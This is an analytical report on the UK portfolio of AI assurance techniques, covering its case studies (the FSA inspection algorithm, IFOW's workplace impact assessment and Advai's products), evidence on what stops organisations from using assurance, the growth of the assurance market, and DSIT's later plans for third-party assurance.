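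The FSA also discloses that it never put the tool into live use, "owing to multiple reasons and competing priorities". *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* (2024), an article based on freedom of information requests, gives more detail. Fifteen councils took part in a six-week pilot in 2022, part of a £100,000 trial. Many councils then found their own ways to reduce the backlog. The FSA also had "ethical concerns" that data on demographics and types of food could produce biases against certain businesses. The model's data included local residents' countries of birth and languages, and apparently whether an outlet could be described as Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian.

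A council considering a similar tool would learn from the FSA's portfolio entry that the FSA had a process for finding bias, but not that worries about bias helped to end the project, which is its most useful lesson. The omission also gives the FSA too little credit for stopping before a possibly unfair tool went into regular use. The FSA has kept its formal assessments confidential, so it is not known whether they prompted that decision.

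### Methods for others to use

The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* describes a method for security agencies that buy AI from companies. The method centres on a system card, a structured document in which the supplier and the agency record evidence about a system's legal position, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. The performance evidence should include separate results for different demographic groups, and the card has space for red-teaming results.

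The institute also proposes contract clauses that would oblige suppliers to share information, and advises agencies on how to assess the completed card, who should be accountable for the decision and what to check after deployment. It reports no numbers and no trial on a real system. It admits the method needs considerable expertise and staff time, and that suppliers may be reluctant to disclose everything. The clauses are a reasonable answer to that reluctance only if the agency has enough bargaining power to insist on them.

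The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research institute, focuses on workers instead of buyers. Its *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is a process for employers that want to use AI to manage staff, for example by allocating shifts or evaluating performance. IFOW developed it with a grant from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

An employer first gets information about the system from the supplier, or records its own design choices if it is building the system. It also commissions technical audits that are written clearly enough for workers to scrutinise. The employer then decides whether the likely effects justify a full assessment. If they do, it involves workers in identifying risks, documents how it will reduce them and sets up continuing monitoring. IFOW recommends a permanent workplace forum where managers and workers' representatives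 can review the system and workers can challenge it. The entry therefore has a much stronger link to contestability than most technical tests do.

IFOW reports no results from any workplace. The only limitation it lists is that it does not specify how to choose a good technical auditor. A greater difficulty, which IFOW acknowledges earlier in the entry, is that employers depend on software suppliers to disclose the necessary information. The process also depends on employers being willing to give workers a real say, which IFOW does not list as a limitation.

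Qualitest, a software testing company, describes a completed advisory project for NHS England. The health service wanted to prepare its software testing for products that use AI, according to an article on HTN, a health technology news site, that quotes the entry at length. Qualitest's data scientists studied how software reached the health service and where existing checks would fall short. They organised their advice around CRISP-DM, a standard sequence of stages for data projects that runs from understanding the business problem to deployment. For each stage, they set out where defects could arise, how they might appear and how to prevent or test for them.

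This could well help a hospital. For instance, a tester used to ordinary software might look for faults in an X-ray product's code and not think to check whether the training scans were labelled with the wrong diagnoses. But Qualitest did not test an AI product in this project. HTN's account gives no figures or limitations, and Qualitest's claim that the work "will maximise their speed-to-market and minimise their risk" is a prediction. Evidence for it would have to come from later projects, such as the number of defects NHS England caught before release.

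### Products for sale

Advai's entries are good examples of product descriptions, though none of these five entries is only that. In *Robustness Assurance Framework for Guardrail Implementation in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the company offers to attack a client's language model with inputs designed to make it fail, then set limits on what the model can output. Advai does not name a client or a model, or state how often the attacks succeeded before and after its work. It admits that the measures are not guaranteed to be fully effective.

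Advai devotes another entry to Advai Insight, a dashboard that summarises the risks of a company's AI systems for managers without technical training. Its limitations are practical ones, since it covers only the systems connected to it and managers may still need experts to interpret what they see. The entry's links to the principles are less convincing. Under contestability, Advai says the dashboard helps a company decide when to retrain or withdraw a model, but this gives a customer wrongly refused a loan by the model no way to challenge the decision.

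Holistic AI's *Audits* describes a service in which the client chooses to examine one or more of bias, robustness, privacy, efficacy and explainability. A buyer who hears that a system has passed such an audit should therefore ask which of these it covered.

A buyer can learn from descriptions like these that a service exists, but not whether it works. A reader can easily miss the difference between a product description and a completed audit when both appear under the same headings.

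### Repeating the work

None of the five main entries gives enough detail on GOV.UK for a reader to repeat a check and compare the results. Resaro's audit comes closest, but only when read with GovTech's article, which gives the sample size, the scoring models, the adjective categories and the regression's structure. A team with its own testimonial tool could build a similar test from these details. To reproduce the original figures, it would also need all the student profiles, the exact prompts and the same version of the language model. The links at the end of the entry lead only to the portfolio and the AI Standards Hub, so a reader has to find GovTech's article separately.

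The FSA's check is harder to repeat because the agency released the model's code in response to a freedom of information request, but not its training data. Without that data, an outsider can see how the model worked but cannot measure how its errors differed between, say, Indian restaurants and pubs.

The Turing Institute and IFOW case studies report no results to reproduce, but a reader can apply their methods. The Turing Institute links to its full report, and IFOW has published its complete guidance free as *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023). IFOW later wrote a practical guide for union representatives, *GWAIA*, so workers as well as employers have instructions to follow. Qualitest's published description is enough to copy its general approach of looking for defects at each stage of a project, but the detailed advice it gave NHS England would be far more useful to another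 hospital.

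## Does a catalogue of examples lead to better assurance?

The case for the portfolio depends on four premises:

1. Organisations neglect assurance partly because they do not know the techniques.
2. Published examples give them that knowledge.
3. The examples are reliable enough to learn from.
4. Buyers who know more create a market for good assurance.

If any of these is false, the portfolio may still interest its readers, but it will do little to improve how organisations check AI.

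### What stops organisations from using assurance

The main evidence that ignorance is a problem comes from CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022), published six months before the portfolio. The technology minister hosted two roundtables in March and April 2022, one with AI developers and one with firms that provide assurance. CDEI also held a symposium with techUK, interviewed people from start-ups, smaller firms and multinationals, and ran an online survey aimed at three sectors. The survey drew 41 responses. Respondents picked the three most pressing barriers in their sector, and CDEI turned their choices into priority ratings. These are some of the main ones:

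| Barrier | Recruitment and HR | Finance | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
| Not knowing which techniques exist | Medium | High | Low |
| Lack of signposted best practice | Not identified | High | High |
| Regulatory uncertainty | Not identified | High | Low |
| No way to get recognition for assurance | Not identified | Low | High |

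Not knowing the techniques was a high-priority barrier only in finance. In the other two sectors, lack of demand mattered more. Many recruitment firms buy their AI from a supplier and assume that the supplier has checked it. A catalogue also does little about two other problems that participants described: senior managers who had never heard of responsible AI and so did not fund it, and companies reluctant to pay for techniques that future regulation might make irrelevant.

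On the other hand, participants asked for repositories that showed which techniques existed and how they applied to particular sectors. The vehicle respondents also had a problem that a catalogue can solve. They rated the absence of relevant standards as a high-priority barrier, although one public database listed more than 175 standards for their sector.

The survey is too small to support strong conclusions about any one sector, and CDEI does not report how many people chose each barrier. It acknowledges that recruitment had fewer respondents, which may explain the gaps in that column. People who attend a symposium on AI assurance are also more likely than most managers to want more material about it.

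DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study of the assurance market, later surveyed a much larger group of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Nearly all were familiar with risk assessments (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or conformity assessments (61%), and only about a third knew of red teaming (35%) or model cards (37%), which are short documents describing a model's purpose, performance and limits.

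Most business leaders have heard of the common techniques, but only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing UK regulation. The portfolio is useful here because a worked example can help somebody who knows what a bias audit is but not how to run one. The search tool is least helpful for the two least familiar techniques, red teaming and model cards, because it has no option for either.

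### Whether readers learn from the examples

There is much less evidence that anyone has learned from the portfolio. DSIT gives no visitor numbers on the guidance page. Its market study does not report whether any of the 1,347 business leaders had heard of the portfolio or used it.

In that study, DSIT lists the portfolio among the steps government had taken to improve understanding, then concludes that it needed to do more because many organisations still struggled to navigate assurance. This does not prove that the portfolio failed, because it had been online for only 17 months and understanding might have been even worse without it. The 2022 survey cannot serve as a baseline because CDEI reported barriers rather than familiarity with each technique.

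The government could test the portfolio's effect directly and fairly cheaply by giving two groups of hospital buyers the same proposal for X-ray software, letting one group use the portfolio, and comparing the checks each group asks the vendor for. Privacy on the Ground's *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use* describes research by Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, on how organisations use such tools, but in Canada, Chile and Singapore. Similar research on the portfolio's readers would be more useful than another count of its entries.

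The portfolio's content gives some reason to doubt that it does. Small firms told CDEI they wanted a library of free tools they could use with little time or expertise. But firms that sell assurance wrote at least 27 of the portfolio's 75 entries, and readers often have to hire the firm to use its method. Participants also wanted to see which techniques suited their sector, but about half of the case studies whose main method is clear are not specific to any industry.

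### Whether the examples are reliable

In 2022, CDEI promised more than a range of options, describing the forthcoming portfolio as a "reference of assurance good practice". It proposed the portfolio to address a lack of signposted good practice, and a planned OECD database to address a lack of knowledge about the techniques. By the launch, CDEI said that inclusion was not an endorsement and that the aim was to show what existed.

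The disclaimer is a fair reply to anyone who accuses the government of approving weak techniques, but it also makes the portfolio less useful to the people who asked for it. Participants in 2022 wanted to know what good assurance looks like, and they cannot learn that from a range of options that may include bad ones.

Suppliers have a commercial interest in submitting only favourable examples to the portfolio. A firm that sells bias audits, for instance, has no reason to submit one that missed something. Inclusion also has publicity value outside GOV.UK. When the consultancy Anekanta AI launched a questionnaire for assessing the risks of AI and biometrics, the trade publication Biometric Update mentioned its place in the portfolio (*UK advisory firm launches AI and biometrics risk assessment tool*).

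In the portfolio's defence, the people who sell a technique often know the most about it, and the catalogue would be far smaller without them. A supplier's account can accurately describe how a method works even if it omits how often the method fails. A hospital could reasonably use such an entry to draw up questions for a vendor, but not to choose an auditor.

Independent research on similar collections suggests that the risk is real. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed AI governance tools, including guidance and questionnaires as well as software, that governments and international organisations had published or promoted. It found that more than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measurement methods that academic research had shown to be problematic. The sample contained 18 tools, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include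 faulty AI fixes, report finds*, so the percentage represents seven of them.

Part of the problem is what Kaye and Dixon call "off-label" use, applying a measure outside the setting it suits. Suppose a hospital used a numerical threshold from American employment law to decide whether X-ray software was fair to different groups of patients. The calculation would be easy, but a threshold for comparing hiring rates can't determine how many missed tumours are acceptable. A catalogue could spread such mistakes, because readers may copy a method without knowing its original purpose.

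Kaye and Dixon do not appear to have assessed the portfolio's case studies. Their organisation, the World Privacy Forum, lists the portfolio in its *AI Governance Tools* data set but leaves the column for the type of tool blank. The 38% figure therefore cannot be applied to the portfolio, and a sample of 18 would be a weak basis for an estimate anyway. They did find the problematic measures in at least 12 items in the OECD's catalogue, which now shares material with the portfolio.

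Kaye and Dixon argue that anyone who hosts such a catalogue is a gatekeeper with a duty to ensure quality and transparency. They recommend better documentation, reviews of the tools and checks for conflicts of interest. Some of this would be easy to add to the portfolio without requiring the government to endorse anything. Each entry could state whether its author sells the technique, whether anyone outside the company has tested it and when somebody last reviewed the text.

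In its 2024 market study, DSIT called the 38% finding "concerning" and used it to show that buyers could not be sure of the quality of assurance tools. In the same study, it proposed putting the portfolio on a new website that would direct users to best practice, but it did not propose any checks on the case studies.

### Whether informed buyers create a good market

Suppose the hospital learns from the portfolio that it can compare a product's error rates across patient groups. It asks three vendors for this comparison, and each hires an assurance firm to produce it. Demand for assurance has grown, but good firms will benefit only if the hospital can tell a careful comparison from a careless one. Otherwise the vendors have a strong incentive to hire the cheapest firm.

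The UK market for AI assurance has grown. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy. It counted 84 specialist firms, compared with 17 in a government study of the AI sector in 2023. But DSIT points out that wider use of AI increases demand for assurance, so the market would probably have grown without a catalogue.

However, DSIT found no infrastructure for establishing whether assurance products worked. Most customers sought assurance to protect their reputations, and such customers may be satisfied with a certificate from a superficial audit. In focus groups, members of the public judged technology by shortcuts such as familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks, and a listing in the portfolio could become another.

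Knowing about a technique also does not give buyers access to the information needed to use it. AI developers were the largest group of assurance suppliers, at 225 of the 524, and DSIT suggests that this may be because they can see how their own models work. An outside assurer depends on the developer to share that information, so the hospital could know exactly which test it wanted and still be unable to commission it.

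Demand for outside checks also remained weak three years after the portfolio's launch. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026), an article about research by the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes demand as well below where it needs to be. Wahl was writing for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and would gain from more demand, but a seller's report of weak demand is more believable than a claim of strong demand would be.

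### The shift to checking the assurers

Government policy since 2024 has increasingly reflected these problems. DSIT published *Introduction to AI assurance* early that year to explain the basics. In November, it announced several further measures in the market study, including an AI Assurance Platform to bring guidance and tools together and a free self-assessment, AI Management Essentials, to give companies a baseline for managing AI. DSIT hoped to build the self-assessment into government procurement. That could affect behaviour more than a catalogue does, because a company that wants a public contract has to consider the buyer's requirements.

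DSIT also promised a plan for third-party assurance, which it published in September 2025. The plan identifies four problems: uncertain quality, a shortage of skilled people, poor access to information and too little research on new methods. Bourne and Leader note in *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance* that UKAS, the national accreditation body, had not accredited any of the existing certifications for AI assurance.

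DSIT considered three ways to improve quality. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountancy body, sets out the arguments:

| Option | What someone would check | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The individual assurer | Firms can demonstrate their staff's credentials | Training providers must first develop qualifications, and AI is changing quickly |
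| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Methods become more consistent fairly soon | Costs could exclude small firms, and fixed standards could become outdated |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | UKAS confirms that the firm is competent and impartial | Few suitable standards exist |

The government chose to start with people, favouring a voluntary code of ethics and work towards professional certification. It left process certification and accreditation for later, and thought it might be too early for a regulated body to register assurers. This order is sensible if the methods are still changing, since a competent person can adapt in ways a certified procedure cannot. Certifying people makes poor work less likely, but a qualified assurer could still test the X-ray software on too few scans, and the hospital couldn't tell from the assurer's certificate whether a particular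 report was any good.

The plan included £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to support research, prototypes and pilot projects, especially for highly capable AI. DSIT expected to open the first round of applications in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists the fund as active in July but does not name any projects.

In 2025 DSIT also raised its 2024 estimate of how large the market could be by 2035, from over £6.53 billion to £18.8 billion. The lower estimate assumes that growth continues at its recent rate, while the higher one is conditional on removing barriers to AI adoption. Neither estimate is evidence that better information for buyers has worked.

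The consortium that DSIT had planned began work in June 2026. BCS leads it, and the other founding organisations are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. There are also two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Its initial term is one year. BCS's *AI assurance* lists what it should produce in that time:

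- a framework of the skills that assurers need
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- an account of the information assurers need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on making the UK's approach compatible with other countries'
- recommendations on how the profession should grow

Assurance companies and AI developers are not among the founding members. techUK represents industry through a separate advisory group, which should limit suppliers' influence over the rules for their own work. However, two founding members could gain work from a new profession, since BCS registers professionals and UKAS accredits certifiers. The Ada Lovelace Institute brings a research perspective, and its *Going pro?* (2025) examines the options for training and certification.

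The portfolio has become less prominent in these plans. In 2024 DSIT intended to host it on the AI Assurance Platform, and ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* still described the platform as a plan in February 2025. DSIT summarises the September 2025 roadmap as three commitments: the consortium, the skills framework and the fund. BCS does not mention the portfolio in its announcement or its list of the consortium's tasks. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) mentions it only as an example of techUK's earlier work.

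Not using the portfolio's case studies may be a missed opportunity. The Turing Institute's case study, for example, includes contract clauses that oblige suppliers to share information, and information sharing is one of the problems the consortium has to examine. Case studies could also show trainee assurers what an audit involves, if someone checked the studies first.

*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes creating demand more directly by having the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, help set requirements for assurance in areas such as critical national infrastructure. UKAS could then certify the firms that meet them, giving public bodies a list of potential suppliers. Unlike a catalogue, this would give firms a paying customer and a clear specification.

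The proposal would require a wider mandate for the institute, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff. The institute also has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed after 17 days. A small assurance firm is in a much weaker position than a national institute to secure access.

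### Reuse and influence

The portfolio's clearest influence is on the OECD's catalogue. The OECD announced that it would feature the portfolio's case studies, and it has republished some, including those from FairNow and NayaOne. It also names the portfolio as a partner, alongside the European Commission and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (OECD's *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI*). Being in the catalogue gives British case studies an international audience they might not find on GOV.UK.

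Appearing in the OECD catalogue as well as the UK portfolio does not mean a technique has had another check. The OECD states that neither it nor its member countries vet or endorse the tools in its catalogue. When the same audit appears in both, the two entries repeat one supplier's description, which a buyer might mistake for two independent recommendations.

The link with the AI Standards Hub is looser. The hub lists the portfolio in its library of reports and position papers (AI Standards Hub's *CDEI portfolio of AI assurance techniques*), and DSIT directs the portfolio's readers to the hub. The two could support each other, since a hospital might find a testing standard in the hub and an example of its use in the portfolio. However, the portfolio has no search field for standards, so the hospital would have to find the matching example itself.

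Within government, DSIT published a further listing for the portfolio on 30 January 2025, shortly after RTA's break-up.

These references show that people who work on AI policy know about the portfolio, but none identifies a regulator that changed its guidance because of a case study, a government that copied its model, or a buyer that asked for a better test.
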